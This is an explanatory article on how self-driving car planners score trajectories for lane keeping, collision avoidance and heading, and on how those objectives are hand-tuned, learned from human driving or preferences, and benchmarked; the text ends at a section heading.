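# Objectives for self-driving planners: how lane keeping, collision avoidance and heading are written or learned, and how they are validated

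## What a planner's objective is, and how lane, collision and heading enter it

A self-driving car's planner is the part of its software that chooses the path and speed for the next few seconds. Many planners generate a set of candidate trajectories, score each one, and pass the best to the controls. A trajectory specifies the car's position, speed and heading at each moment. The rule that produces the scores is the planner's objective. Engineers call it a cost when the planner minimizes it and a reward when the planner maximizes it. *Reward (Mis)design for autonomous driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2023) lists other names for nearly the same thing from neighbouring fields, such as utility and fitness.

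The objective matters because people want conflicting things from a driver. A car that never leaves the middle of its lane will pass some cyclists too closely, and a car that keeps three metres from everything will not get down a narrow street. Numbers in the software determine how much lane keeping the car gives up for clearance, and how much of both it gives up for progress.

### From sensors to steering

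Hu (2025), in *Technical Speaking*, a post for the self-driving company Motional, lists the successive stages of the traditional software design as sensors, perception, tracking, prediction and planning. Perception finds the road and the objects on it, tracking follows those objects over time, and prediction estimates where they will go. *A Survey on Autonomous Driving Datasets* (2024) describes the stage after planning, control, which turns the plan into throttle, brake and steering commands and corrects the car's errors in following it.

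Hu, Chang and Wang (2025), in *A Review of Learning-Based Motion Planning*, divide planning into three layers. Route planning finds the way to the destination, behaviour planning chooses manoeuvres such as following, yielding or changing lane, and trajectory planning works out the next few seconds in detail. They write trajectory planning as an optimisation problem, in which the planner looks for the sequence of controls with the lowest total cost over a fixed number of short time steps. Each state must follow from the previous one according to the vehicle's dynamics, the states and controls must stay within bounds, and the car must stay in free space.

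Planners often compare a limited number of candidate trajectories to get a usable answer in time. *Mosaic* (Le Large, Steiner and colleagues, 2026) describes PDM-Closed, a rule-based planner that builds fifteen candidates, one for each combination of five target speeds and three lateral positions (on the lane's centreline and one metre to either side). It simulates how the car would follow each one, scores the results, and then repeats the process. *Results of the 2024 CommonRoad Motion Planning Competition for Autonomous Vehicles* (Huang, Yan and colleagues, 2025) describes a winning entry that looked three seconds ahead and normally replanned every 0.3 seconds, so the car drove about a tenth of each trajectory before a new one replaced it.

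Planners of this kind have been on public roads for years. *Baidu Apollo EM Motion Planner* (Fan, Zhu and colleagues, 2018) reports that its planner had run on dozens of cars and covered about 68,000 kilometres by May 2018. Since then, companies have replaced much of the hand-written logic with machine learning, but their planners still score trajectories. Motional's newer planner uses one learned model to generate trajectories and another to rank them. *AI Alignment* (Bagnell, 2024) reports that the self-driving truck company Aurora also proposes and ranks trajectories many times a second, with a ranking that comes mainly from the recorded driving of experts. A learned planner of this type still has an objective, but it is harder to read than a hand-written one.

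### Adding the features up

The simplest objective is a weighted sum. Engineers pick some measurable quantities, called features, such as the distance to the lane boundary or the harshness of braking. Each feature gets a weight, the number that sets how much it counts against the others:

cost = w₁ × feature₁ + w₂ × feature₂ + … + wₙ × featureₙ

*CommonRoad* (Althoff, Koschi and Manzinger, 2017), a public collection of planning problems, provides fourteen ready-made terms for such sums. Most are integrals over the trajectory, so a car that is half a metre off centre for four seconds receives twice the penalty of one that is off by the same distance for two. The terms have different units, with lateral position in metres squared, heading in radians squared and travel time in seconds. A weight therefore both expresses importance and converts one unit into another, and a large weight may belong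 to an unimportant term whose values are small.

For the 2024 contest, a jury set the weights at 0.01 for jerk (the rate of change of acceleration), 22 for steering rate, 8 for nearness to obstacles and 5 for distance from the lane centre. An older set that Althoff and colleagues adapted from earlier work has 0.1 for nearness to obstacles and 10 for distance from the lane centre. The obstacle weight is therefore 1.6 times the lane-centre weight in the contest objective and 0.01 times in the older one. The objectives also differ in other terms, so this 160-fold difference does not measure how much they disagree about safety, but it does show how little convention there is. Althoff and colleagues also remark that most published work omits its weights.

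Elsner (2018), in *Optimizing Passenger Comfort in Cost Functions for Trajectory Planning*, describes a 2016 simulation that varied one weight at a time between 0 and 1 while keeping the start, goal and obstacles the same. Raising the weight on lane-centre offset kept the car nearer its lane centre but brought it closer to obstacles. Raising the weight on obstacles did the reverse. The researchers then ranked whole sets of weights, and the best set depended on which measures the ranking included. When the ranking included speed and curvature as well as lane position and clearance, the best set had half the obstacle weight and three and a half times the path-length weight of the best set without them.

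Other planners share these problems. *Leveraging Swarm Intelligence to Drive Autonomously* (2024) uses an objective that sums nine terms, including distance from the edge of the driving area, alignment with the lane and clearance from obstacles. It warns that some of the terms conflict, so designers must balance them carefully.

### Lane position, clearance and heading as numbers

"Staying in lane" can mean two different measurements. Lateral offset is the sideways distance from the car's centre to the centre of its lane. Lane-boundary distance is the gap between the side of the car and the nearest lane line or road edge. For a car pointing straight along its lane:

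lane-boundary distance = (lane width − car width) / 2 − offset

An objective that contains only the offset from the lane centre gives the same score to a car inside its lane and a truck that has crossed the line. A car 2.0 m wide in a 3.5 m lane has 0.75 m on each side when centred, so an offset of 0.30 m leaves it 0.45 m from the nearer line. A truck 2.6 m wide in a 3.0 m lane has 0.20 m on each side, so the same offset puts it 0.10 m over the line.

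The usual formulas differ in shape too. Planners commonly square the offset from the lane centre, so small deviations add little penalty and large ones add much more, with no jump where the lane ends. Boundary terms tend to rise steeply near the edge. *Situation-Aware Feedback-Predictive Control Framework for Lane-Less Dense Traffic* (2026) uses the inverse square of the distance to the road edge, so halving the distance quadruples the penalty. Traffic without lanes has no lane centre to measure from, so the planner has to use the road edge instead.

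The simplest collision feature is clearance, the shortest distance between the outlines of the car and another road user or object. Fan and colleagues measured it between bounding boxes. Their penalty was zero beyond a certain range, rose as the gap shrank within that range, and jumped to a very large value below a safety buffer. The CommonRoad penalty decays exponentially with distance and counts only the obstacle with the highest penalty at each moment.

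Clearance doesn't account for speed. A stationary van 30 m ahead is no danger to a stationary car, but a car doing 15 m/s would hit it in two seconds. Time to collision measures this as the number of seconds until two road users would touch if both kept their present motion. However, a car passing close beside the van on a parallel line has no time to collision, because the two would never touch. Planners therefore often use both clearance and time to collision. Le Large and colleagues cap time to collision at three seconds, rescale it to run from 0 to 1, and give it a weight of 7, against 5 for progress and 2 for comfort. Below the cap, one extra second before a predicted collision is worth a little under half of the full progress score.

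A third approach estimates the probability of a collision. *Language-Driven Cost Optimization for Autonomous Driving* (2026) penalizes each trajectory in proportion to that probability and adds a fixed, very high penalty once the probability exceeds 5 per cent. A language model adjusts the planner's weights to suit the situation and the passenger's request, but it cannot change the fixed penalty.

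Heading error is the angle between the direction the car points and the direction of the lane. It overlaps with lateral offset, because a car cannot move sideways without turning a little. Moving 1.45 m sideways over 20 m of road takes an average heading error of about 4 degrees.

### A parked van

An invented example shows how these features trade against each other. The numbers are illustrative and come from no real planner.

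A lane is 3.5 m wide and the car is 2.0 m wide. A parked van blocks 1.2 m of the lane, which leaves 2.3 m. The planner has three candidates. In option A the car stops behind the van, and the objective charges a flat 5 for making no progress. In option B it squeezes past inside the lane, with 0.15 m between it and the van and 0.15 m between it and the centre line. In option C it crosses the centre line by 0.7 m and passes the van with a full metre to spare. For B and C the cost is

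cost = offset² + k × exp(−gap / 0.5 m)

with distances in metres. The exponential equals 1 when the car touches the van and shrinks by a factor of about 2.7 for every half metre of gap. The weight k sets how much closeness to the van counts against distance from the lane centre.

Option B has an offset of 0.60 m, so its penalty is 0.36 + 0.741k. Option C has an offset of 1.45 m and a penalty of 2.10 + 0.135k.

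| Option | Offset | Gap to van | Cost at k = 1 | Cost at k = 10 | Cost at k = 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: stop behind the van | – | – | **5.00** | **5.00** | 5.00 (lowest) |
| B: squeeze past in lane | 0.60 m | 0.15 m | 1.10 (lowest) | 7.77 | 22.58 |
| C: cross the centre line | 1.45 m | 1.0 m | 2.24 | 3.46 (lowest) | 6.16 |

B and C have equal scores when 0.36 + 0.741k = 2.10 + 0.135k, which gives k of about 2.9. C's score equals that of stopping when k is about 21.4. With the same road, van and candidates, the weight k alone determines whether the car squeezes past (below 2.9), crosses the line (between 2.9 and 21.4) or waits (above 21.4). Because the van is parked, every later planning cycle produces the same three scores, so a car that waits will wait forever.

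No value of k is obviously right. Someone who thinks of k as the importance of avoiding collisions might set it high to be safe, and get a car that blocks the street. Le Large and colleagues guard against this with a separate factor that lowers the score of trajectories that hardly move. A candidate that covers a tenth of the expected distance keeps half its score.

The other constants matter as much as k. The contest objective has the same general form, but its obstacle term fades over 5 m instead of the half metre inside the exponential here. With 5 m in the van example, a gap of 1.0 m is hardly better than one of 0.15 m, and the planner never chooses option C. The car squeezes past for k up to about 4.8 and waits for anything higher. The formula also ignores the centre line. If the objective keeps the half metre but adds a fixed penalty of 2 for crossing the line, the planner chooses C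 only for k between about 6.2 and 6.6.

The planner's choice also depends on which candidates it considers. A planner with only PDM-Closed's three lateral positions could choose neither B nor C. It would hit the van from the centre position or the one on the van's side. In the third position, it would pass the van with a gap of 0.55 m while 0.25 m over the line.

A low k causes a worse problem. Suppose the planner also considers a path that scrapes along the side of the van, with a gap of zero and an offset of 0.45 m. Its cost is 0.20 + k. When k is below about 0.6, this is less than the cost of passing with 0.15 m to spare, so the objective as written ranks contact above a narrow gap. Designers rarely rely on the weights to prevent this. Before computing any cost, the contest threw out every trajectory that hit something or left the road, and *Situation-Aware Feedback-Predictive Control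 Framework for Lane-Less Dense Traffic* assigns an infinite cost to overlapping outlines. Some researchers go further and replace the sum with ranked rules for everything that affects safety.

### Adding a heading term

The objective can also penalize heading error with a term equal to 1 minus the cosine of the angle between the car's heading and the lane direction. This term is 0 when the car points along the lane, 0.004 at 5 degrees, 0.015 at 10 degrees, 1 when the car is perpendicular to the lane, and 2, its maximum, when the car faces the wrong way.

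When weighted equally with the squared offset, the heading term has almost no effect in ordinary driving. A heading error of ten degrees adds the same penalty as being 12 cm off centre. When the car steers around the van, the term changes the totals only in the third decimal place, and the thresholds for k stay the same. Driving against traffic adds the same penalty as an offset of 1.4 m, even if the car is centred in the lane and the offset term is zero. The heading term therefore penalises large errors that the other two features can miss.

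A heavier weight changes the role of the heading term. Althoff and colleagues used the squared heading angle in their lane-change demonstration, with a weight of 50 on heading and 1 on lane-centre offset. A heading error of ten degrees is then penalized as much per second as being 1.2 m from the reference path. This favours gradual lane changes, and in the van example it would penalize any sharp swerve.

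A small heading error can also cause a collision even though the cosine term barely penalises it. If the car is 4.5 m long, turning it by 5 degrees about its centre moves its front corner about 0.19 m further out to one side and its opposite rear corner as far to the other. Option B leaves only 0.15 m on each side, so a heading error with a penalty of 0.004 is enough to hit the van. The planner will detect this only if it computes the gap from the car's true outline at every moment, which is one reason planners check rectangles or polygons rather than relying on the distance between centres.

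### Two questions

The van example does not show where the terms, their weights and the constants inside them should come from. Engineers can write them by hand or infer them from how people drive. They can also use a much simpler reward and let a system learn from enormous amounts of simulated driving, or remove safety from the sum and enforce it with fixed limits. The example is simple, with only three features and one van, but Xiong, Eappen and Jagannathan (2025), in *FLoRA*, call writing scoring rules by hand a significant challenge.

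The harder question may be how to tell whether an objective is right before a car drives on it. Knox and colleagues looked for research on how to measure whether an objective matches the interests of the people it affects, and found none. They report anecdotally that designers commonly train a driving system on a candidate objective, watch what it does, and think about which part of the objective might explain the behaviour they dislike.

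## The case for writing the cost function by hand

The main argument for a hand-written objective is that engineers can read it to find out why the car did something. In August 2013 a Mercedes-Benz S-Class drove itself along the 103 km Bertha Benz route from Mannheim to Pforzheim. On its first drive it stopped behind a double-parked delivery van and stayed there until the safety driver took over. Ziegler, Dang and colleagues explain in *Making Bertha Drive* that they had forbidden the car to enter the opposite lane by more than one metre. An engineer who wants a different outcome knows which number to change, and can work out beforehand what else the change would permit.

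Engineers can also trace a requirement to the term that implements it. In the same planner, the speed limit in the digital map set the target speed, and the grip of the tyres set the cap on total acceleration. Hu and colleagues write that rule-based designs are interpretable and their safety can be verified, but that these designs often fail to generalize to complex scenes.

### Planning along and across the lane

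*Optimal Trajectory Generation for Dynamic Street Scenarios in a Frenet Frame* (Werling et al., 2010) presents a form of hand-written planning that is now in textbooks. It describes the car's position by s, the distance along the lane's centre line, and d, the sideways offset from that line, instead of x and y. This mostly removes the road's curvature from the problem, because a car that follows the centre line perfectly has d = 0 even through bends.

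The cost of a sideways manoeuvre is

cost = k_j × ∫ jerk² dt + k_t × T + k_d × d₁²

where T is the duration of the manoeuvre and d₁ is the offset at its end. The first term favours comfort, the second penalizes slowness and the third pulls the car towards the lane centre. The cheapest curve for any cost of this form is a fifth-degree polynomial, whatever the weights. The proof is short. Suppose some other curve were cheapest. The fifth-degree polynomial with the same start, end and duration would have the same second and third terms and a smaller jerk integral, so the other curve could not have been cheapest after all.

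The planner can therefore search a set of polynomials instead of every possible curve. It generates polynomials for sideways motion with various end offsets and durations, does the same for speed along the lane, and combines every sideways motion with every forward one. It discards the combinations that hit something or exceed the limits on acceleration and turning, then picks the one with the lowest cost. The remainder of an optimal curve is itself optimal, so a car that replans every 100 milliseconds keeps to its earlier plan unless something gets in the way.

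The effect of a weight can be worked out on paper. For a lane change of width D that starts and ends with no sideways motion, the jerk integral is 720 D²/T⁵, and the cheapest duration is

T = (3600 × D² × k_j / k_t)^(1/6)

With D = 3.5 m and equal weights, this gives a manoeuvre lasting 5.9 seconds, with a peak sideways acceleration of about 0.6 m/s². Doubling the weight on time shortens the manoeuvre by only 11 per cent. Halving the original duration requires 64 times the original weight and raises the peak acceleration to 2.3 m/s².

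Werling and Kammel handle obstacles outside this cost. They enlarge the car's outline by a safety distance and reject any trajectory on which the enlarged outline touches something. They avoided penalties for nearness because, in their experience, these need complicated tuning and make the car unpredictable. The outline also grows a little towards the end of the plan, which keeps the car from passing obstacles more closely than it needs to.

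The choice of weights still affects how the car drives. In a simulated highway test, the car's desired speed was 5 m/s above the traffic's. With roughly equal weights on the lateral and longitudinal costs, the car followed the vehicle ahead. With a much lower lateral weight, it overtook slower cars, and later in the run it drove in a way that Werling and Kammel call reckless, although the planner had checked every manoeuvre for collisions.

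The Bertha planner solved one continuous optimization instead of using a set of candidates. Its cost function added up the squares of five quantities over the plan: offset from the middle of the driving corridor, deviation from a reference velocity, acceleration, jerk and rate of turn. Ziegler, Bender and colleagues (2014), in *Trajectory planning for Bertha*, describe this objective as expressing dynamic feasibility and comfort. Staying in the corridor and avoiding collisions were hard constraints. Before the optimization, a separate step determined whether to pass each obstacle on the left or the right, and set a stop line if no gap was wide enough.

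The car handled 155 traffic lights and 18 roundabouts, and the safety driver never had to intervene suddenly. Besides the van, the only obstacle that stopped the car and that it could not get past on its own was a construction site blocking the lane. Some passengers compared it to a learner driver, and Ziegler and colleagues judged that it drove far worse overall than an attentive human.

### What each way of writing a feature gets wrong

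A penalty on squared offset treats a shift towards the kerb the same as a shift towards oncoming traffic, and it penalizes a car for moving over to give a cyclist room. Werling and Kammel penalize only the offset at the end of the manoeuvre, so a path that swings wide and comes back is penalized for its jerk but not for its time off centre. In *Kinematics-Aware Latent World Models for Data-Efficient Autonomous Driving*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2026) reward a simulated car for progress and subtract its offset divided by the lane width. This linear penalty discourages small shifts more, because the first ten centimetres off centre reduce the reward as much as any later ten, whereas a squared penalty adds very little for them.

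A barrier term rises steeply near the lane edge, so it is sensitive to measurement error. If the penalty is the inverse square of the gap in metres, a true gap of 0.3 m gives a penalty of 11. The Bertha team wanted to locate the car to within 20 cm. Errors of up to 20 cm would give the same gap a penalty anywhere from 4 to 100, and the car might steer sharply away from a line it was not about to cross. A barrier that goes to infinity at the line also prevents the car from crossing it for any reason.

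A flat penalty for crossing is closer to how the law treats a solid line. However, it doesn't discourage driving close to the line, and it doesn't increase as the car moves further across. If the penalty applies for every second over the line, it also favours speeding up in the oncoming lane.

For collisions, a common choice is a clearance penalty with a Gaussian falloff, exp(−gap²/2σ²). It is smooth and fades quickly with distance, but it is almost flat near contact, so the slope that moves the optimizer's path away from an obstacle is weakest where the car touches it. With σ at 0.5 m, the penalty is 1 at contact, 0.96 at 0.15 m, 0.61 at 0.5 m and 0.14 at 1 m. The first 0.15 m of clearance removes 4 per cent of the penalty, compared with 26 per cent for the exponential in the parked-van example.

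Time to collision ignores tailgating. A car 2 m behind a lorry, with both travelling at 30 m/s, has no finite time to collision because the gap is not closing. Werling and Kammel instead set a target gap for following, equal to a fixed distance plus an amount proportional to the speed of the vehicle ahead.

The probability of a collision accounts for uncertainty but not severity, so a 4 per cent chance of scraping a bollard scores the same as a 4 per cent chance of hitting a pedestrian at 50 km/h. The estimate can also fall merely because the forecast is less certain. If the forecast puts a cyclist directly in the car's path, a vaguer forecast spreads the cyclist's possible positions over more of the road and lowers the estimated chance of a hit.

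Le Large and colleagues score a predicted collision by how much of the car's area overlaps the other object. If a car 4.5 m long and 2.0 m wide hits something with an overlap of 1 m by 0.2 m, that is about 2 per cent of its area, so it keeps about 98 per cent of its collision score. To address this, they separately reject any trajectory with an at-fault collision in the next two seconds. Li and colleagues subtract 40 points for either a crash or leaving the road, so that part of their reward does not favour driving onto the verge over hitting another vehicle.

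The two usual heading terms, the squared angle error and 1 minus its cosine, are nearly interchangeable in normal driving. Up to about 30 degrees, the squared angle in radians is almost exactly twice the cosine term, so a change of weight turns one into the other. When the car faces backwards, the squared angle reaches 9.9, while the cosine term reaches only 2. The squared angle also produces a large false penalty if the software treats a heading of 359 degrees as 359 degrees away from a lane at 0, instead of one degree. The cosine term avoids that problem but flattens out near 180 degrees, so a car facing backwards barely lowers its cost by starting to turn round.

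The Bertha planner penalizes heading error through its velocity term instead of a separate heading term. The velocity term squares the difference between the car's velocity and a reference velocity that points along the lane. For a car at the reference speed v with heading error θ, this equals 2v²(1 − cos θ). A 5-degree error scores 0.76 at 10 m/s and 5.9 at 100 km/h. It is sensible for the penalty to rise with speed, since the same angle takes a faster car out of its lane sooner. But when the car is stationary, its heading doesn't affect the score, so stopping at right angles to the lane scores the same as stopping straight.

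### A hand-written cost that passengers can adjust

Hand-written planners usually keep the same weights on every trip. An exception is the 2026 planner in *Language-Driven Cost Optimization for Autonomous Driving*, whose weights a language model adjusts. The planner takes its current plan, makes many random variations of the steering and acceleration, simulates each one and computes its cost. It then averages the variations, with cheap ones counting far more than expensive ones, carries out the first step and starts again. The cost is

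cost = path deviation + speed error + steering angle + acceleration + steering rate + risk

and each term has its own adjustable weight, apart from the fixed penalty within the risk term for a collision probability above 5 per cent.

An expert set nominal weights by hand: 300 for path deviation, 100 for collision probability, 2.2 for speed error, 2.0 for steering angle, 0.5 for acceleration and 0.1 for steering rate. The language model, GPT-4o-mini, receives descriptions of each term and the scene, some rules of thumb and the passenger's request. It returns a target speed and a whole number from 1 to 10 for each weight. The software divides each number by the average of all six and multiplies the result by the nominal weight. Only the ratios between the numbers matter, so the model cannot raise all the weights at once. The model explains the change in everyday language, and the passenger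 must confirm it before the planner uses the new weights.

The researchers tested requests on a simulated merge into traffic. The weights changed in sensible directions. "I'm feeling dizzy" raised the weights on acceleration and steering, while "We are very late, please be quick" raised the weight on speed and doubled the usual target speed to 20 m/s. The effect on the ride was less clear. The paper concludes that requests for comfort reduced acceleration and steering rate, but both averages were higher after the dizzy request (0.25 m/s² and 0.67 rad/s) than after the follow-up request to drive normally (0.22 m/s² and 0.62 rad/s). The late passenger's car steered faster, at 0.85 rad/s, but its average speed was 3.52 m/s, compared with 3.50 m/s for normal driving. Traffic determined the car's speed, and every merge took between 10.0 and 10.4 seconds.

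A second test used a ramp where another driver would not make room. When the scene description put safety before progress, the car yielded, merged and was then slow to regain speed. When the car was described as already merged and facing no immediate risk, which was false at the start of the test, it crashed. Switching from the first description to the second after the merge was safe and quick, but someone or something has to make that switch at the right moment.

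The published numbers can be used to trace the crash. Under the cautious description, the weights are about 150 for collision probability and 1.2 for speed. Under the other description, the collision weight was 100, its nominal value, and the speed weight was 3.1, so speed counted nearly four times as much relative to risk.

The fixed penalty did not prevent the crash either. Such a penalty fails if the predicted risk stays below the threshold until it is too late to avoid a crash. It also fails if every candidate plan exceeds the threshold, because they all receive the same penalty and only the adjustable terms affect their ranking. The published results do not show which of these happened.

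### The 2023 nuPlan result and what has overtaken it

The best-known evidence for hand-written planners comes from nuPlan, a benchmark built on 1,300 hours of recorded driving. The planner controls a simulated car for 15 seconds at a time and is scored from 0 to 100 on progress, comfort, safety margins and following the rules. In the non-reactive version, the other vehicles replay their recorded paths, and in the reactive version they respond to the car.

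Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues (2023), in *Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning*, compared planners on 1,118 of these scenarios. The simplest was the Intelligent Driver Model, a car-following formula from 2000:

acceleration = a × [1 − (v/v₀)^δ − (s*/s)²]

The car accelerates unless its speed v is near the target v₀ or the gap s to the vehicle ahead has shrunk to the safety margin s*. Engineers choose a, v₀, s* and δ by hand. This formula scored 76 with non-reactive traffic and 77 with reactive traffic, compared with 73 and 72 for the best learned planner. PDM-Closed, which uses the formula to build its fifteen candidate trajectories, scored 93 and 92. In the reactive test, its score fell to 89 without the lateral positions, 88 without the choice of speeds and 86 without its forecast of other road users.

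The planner that won the 2023 nuPlan challenge had a learned component, but that component changed only the part of the plan beyond two seconds. The simulator's controller used only the first two seconds, so the hand-written part of the planner determined how the car drove. *Towards learning-based planning* (2024), the benchmark team's account of the challenge, concludes that learned planners needed their output processed further to drive well in closed loop.

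Dauner and colleagues acknowledge that PDM-Closed never changes lanes, needs a detailed map and receives the true positions of other road users. Its scoring function also closely resembles the benchmark's own, so part of its lead may have come from fitting the test. *Old-School Planners Drive (Sometimes) Better Than Learned Ones* (Look, 2026) avoids that problem with planners that use their own cost functions. One, derived from Werling and Kammel's method, scored 90.0 and 90.4 on the same scenarios. On a harder set with reactive traffic, it beat PDM-Closed by 79.3 to 75.2.

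Newer planners have since passed the 2023 result, as scores collected by Look, by Le Large and colleagues, and by *Who Responds When the Driver Is Gone?* (2026) indicate:

| Planner | Type | Non-reactive | Reactive |
|---|---|---|---|
| PDM-Closed | hand-written | 92.8 | 92.1 |
| Diffusion Planner | learned | 89.9 | 82.8 |
| Flow Planner | learned | 90.4 | 83.3 |
| FlowDrive | learned | 91.2 | 85.4 |
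| CaRL | learned | 91.3 | 90.6 |
| GIGAFLOW | learned | – | 93.8 |
| FlowDrive* | learned, with rules | 94.8 | 93.0 |
| Mosaic | PDM-Closed and FlowDrive* | 95.6 | 94.2 |

GIGAFLOW is the only purely learned planner here that beats PDM-Closed. Mosaic, which chooses at each step between PDM-Closed's trajectory and a learned planner's, has the highest scores. The differences at the top are small, and a replay of the human driver's recorded path scores only 93.5 in non-reactive traffic, so the benchmark has little room left to separate good planners.

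Results elsewhere depend on the kind of road. On NAVSIM, another benchmark, *CLOVER* (2026) reports 94.5 for a learned planner, against 89.1 for PDM-Closed and 94.8 for a human driver. In simulated work zones, *Dash2Sim* (2026) found that PDM-Closed beat every purely learned planner by 20 to 35 points in non-reactive tests. But PDM-Closed was very conservative, and a learned planner with a rule-based safety mechanism did better. Hand-written designs have also improved. *RAD-LAD* (2026) reports that its rule-based planner, which can replan its route, significantly outperforms PDM-Closed.

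### The objection that engineers tune until it looks right

The usual criticism of hand-written costs is that the weights come from trial and error. An expert adjusted the weights of 300 for path deviation and 100 for collision risk until the simulated car drove smoothly and safely, rather than deriving them from a safety requirement. Weights that suit one vehicle on a highway may not suit another in a village, so each new situation can require more tuning.

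Defenders reply that this tuning is at least visible and repeatable, because the weights are a short list that engineers can compare between software versions and the search for them can follow a fixed procedure. *Look* tuned sixteen textbook planners by random search, trying random sets of weights and safety margins and keeping the best. For nuPlan, the search used 84 training scenarios and judged each set by the benchmark's official score. For nuScenes, a set of recorded drives, it used 120 scenes and minimized the sum of the average distance from the human's path and the collision rate.

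Look then tested the planners in HUGSIM, a simulator that renders realistic camera images, with the nuScenes settings unchanged. It used UniAD, a learned system that plans a path from such images, keeping its perception and replacing only its planner. Nine of the sixteen textbook planners scored higher than the learned one, and seven scored lower. The best scored 41.8, compared with 32.0 for UniAD's planner, and hit the stationary car in 13 of 80 scenarios, compared with 31. It had no advantage against cars that steered at it, because the forecasts it relied on did not include the turn. UniAD dates from 2023, and a newer learned model, WA-JEPA, scores 44.9 on the same scenarios.

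The failures were also fairly easy to diagnose. The weakest group of planners fixes the path first and then searches for a speed along it. With the weights from nuScenes, these planners barely accelerated from their starting speed and completed little of the route. An engineer can see that in the numbers and correct it. Visible mistakes do not always get corrected, though, and Knox and colleagues found flaws in published reward functions.

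Random search makes the tuning repeatable, but someone still has to write the score it tunes against. Look adds an average distance in metres to a collision rate, which is itself a weighted sum with weights that had to be chosen.

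## The case for learning the objective from human drivers

Most people who drive well could not write down the objective they drive by, and Abbeel and Ng (2004) admitted in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that they could not either. A highway driver balances following distance, the kerb, pedestrians, speed, and perhaps a slight preference for the middle lane and a dislike of changing lanes too often. A written objective needs an exact weight for each. Abbeel and Ng pointed out that people teach the young to drive by demonstrating rather than by listing weights.

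Drivers' choices reveal the weights they place on competing goals. Someone who passes a parked van shows how much lane position they will give up for clearance, and so does someone who watches two simulated passes and picks the one they prefer. Inverse reinforcement learning infers an objective from examples of driving, assuming the driver was close to optimal for it. Preference learning infers one from a person's choices between pairs of trajectories.

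An objective learned from a driver still applies when the traffic changes. Software could instead copy the driver's actions directly, but Abbeel and Ng argued that blindly following a recorded path would not work on a highway, because the traffic is different each time. In a test on a grid of squares with hidden rewards, their method of learning the objective came close to the expert's performance with far fewer demonstrations than copying needed.

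### Matching a driver's averages

Abbeel and Ng assumed that the driver's reward is a weighted sum of known features with unknown weights. Any way of driving produces an average total for each feature, such as time spent in the right lane, and its expected reward is the sum of these averages, each multiplied by its weight. If the car's averages equal the driver's, the car gets the same expected reward as the driver, whatever the weights are. If the two lists of averages are a distance ε apart, the expected rewards differ by at most ε, provided the absolute values of the weights add up to no more than 1.

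The method starts with an arbitrary way of driving and searches for the weights under which the human outscores everything the software has tried so far by the widest margin. It then works out the best way of driving for those weights, adds it to those already tried and searches again. When no weights give the human a margin larger than ε, the software has found a way of driving, or a mixture of several, that is nearly as good as the human's.

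The test was a simulated three-lane highway. The car travelled at a fixed 25 m/s, faster than all the other traffic, and could steer into any lane or onto the verge on either side. Because it could not brake, it sometimes had to leave the road to avoid a crash. The features recorded which of these five positions the car was in and how far away the closest car in its lane was. One of the two researchers drove for two minutes in each of five styles, some of them deliberately dangerous, and the software reproduced every style. These are some of the weights it used for three of them:

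| Style demonstrated | Collision | Left lane | Middle lane | Right lane |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nice: avoid collisions, prefer the right lane | −0.077 | 0.008 | 0.008 | 0.032 |
| Nasty: hit as many cars as possible | 0.234 | 0.009 | 0.049 | 0.058 |
| Middle lane, ignoring other cars | 0.009 | −0.277 | 0.813 | −0.510 |

The signs of the weights make sense, and the collision weight is close to zero for the driver who ignored other cars, but the sizes are harder to accept. Under the "nice" weights, being in the right lane instead of the middle one is worth 0.024 per time step, so about a third of a second in the right lane makes up for a tenth of a second of collision. The careful driver surely did not weigh them that way. Abbeel and Ng warned that their method may never recover the driver's true reward, because its guarantee covers only the resulting driving.

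### Fitting the weights by maximum entropy

Real drivers are also inconsistent, and no single set of weights makes everything they do optimal. *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a 2008 paper on navigation and driving, handles this by treating behaviour as a matter of probability:

P(trajectory) = exp(reward) / (sum of exp(reward) over all the trajectories available)

Trajectories with equal rewards are equally likely, and each extra unit of reward makes a trajectory about 2.7 times as likely. Under this model, drivers can make mistakes, but bad ones are rare.

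The software then looks for the weights that make the recorded driving most probable. For each weight, the slope of the log probability is the driver's average for the feature minus the model's average. If the model's trajectories come closer to obstacles than the driver did, the software raises the penalty on closeness. It stops adjusting the weights when the averages match. The method is called "maximum entropy" because, of all the probability distributions with those averages, the exponential form assumes the least beyond them.

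Suppose 100 drivers pass the parked van from earlier, and 90 cross the centre line (option C) while 10 squeeze past in their lane (option B). The cost was offset² plus k times a closeness term, which is 0.741 for B and 0.135 for C. With k at 3, the model predicts that only 52 per cent of drivers will cross. The predicted average closeness is 0.43, compared with 0.20 for the 100 drivers, so k has to rise until the two averages match, which happens at 6.5.

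If all 100 drivers had crossed, no value of k would be best, because every increase would improve the fit a little. The same thing happens with collisions, which careful drivers almost never have.

### Learning from choices

*Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions* (Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues, 2017) gives two reasons for asking people to choose between trajectories instead of watching them drive. Some manoeuvres, such as aggressive ones, are hard to demonstrate. A reward inferred from watching people drive also depends heavily on which situations came up in training, whereas with queries the software can select the situations.

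Their software shows a person two trajectories, A and B, and asks which is better. The usual choice model is the maximum-entropy formula with only two options:

P(person chooses A) = 1 / (1 + exp(reward of B − reward of A))

The software keeps a range of candidate weights and adjusts its belief in each one after every answer. Suppose it is considering three values of k for the parked van, with equal belief in each, and the person says that crossing the line is better than squeezing past:

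| Candidate k | Belief before | Predicted chance of this answer | Belief after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33% | 24% | 14% |
| 3 | 33% | 52% | 30% |
| 10 | 33% | 99% | 56% |

To get the last column, the software multiplies each belief by the predicted chance and rescales the results so they add up to 100 per cent. One answer raises the average k from 4.7 to 6.7 but doesn't rule out k = 1, because the model allows for people who pick the option they like less.

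Sadigh and colleagues chose each question to remove as much belief as possible. Before rescaling, the answer above removes 42 per cent of the total belief, and the opposite answer would have removed 58 per cent. The expected removal, weighted by how likely each answer is, is 49 per cent. The software avoids questions whose answers every candidate predicts with confidence, because they remove almost no belief.

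Under this rule, a question can get the highest possible score even if the software learns nothing from the answer. If the two trajectories are identical, every candidate gives each answer a 50 per cent chance, so the question removes half of the belief, which is the most any question can score. *Preference-based Learning of Reward Function Features* (Katz, Maleki and colleagues, 2021) notes that later work got better results by choosing the question expected to yield the most information.

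Both rules can also produce odd questions. Katz and colleagues show one in which people had to choose between a car that repeatedly crashes into another vehicle and a car that leaves the road and reverses. They instead used a rule that picks two sets of weights that are both plausible but far apart, and shows the best trajectory for each.

### The features in the driving simulator

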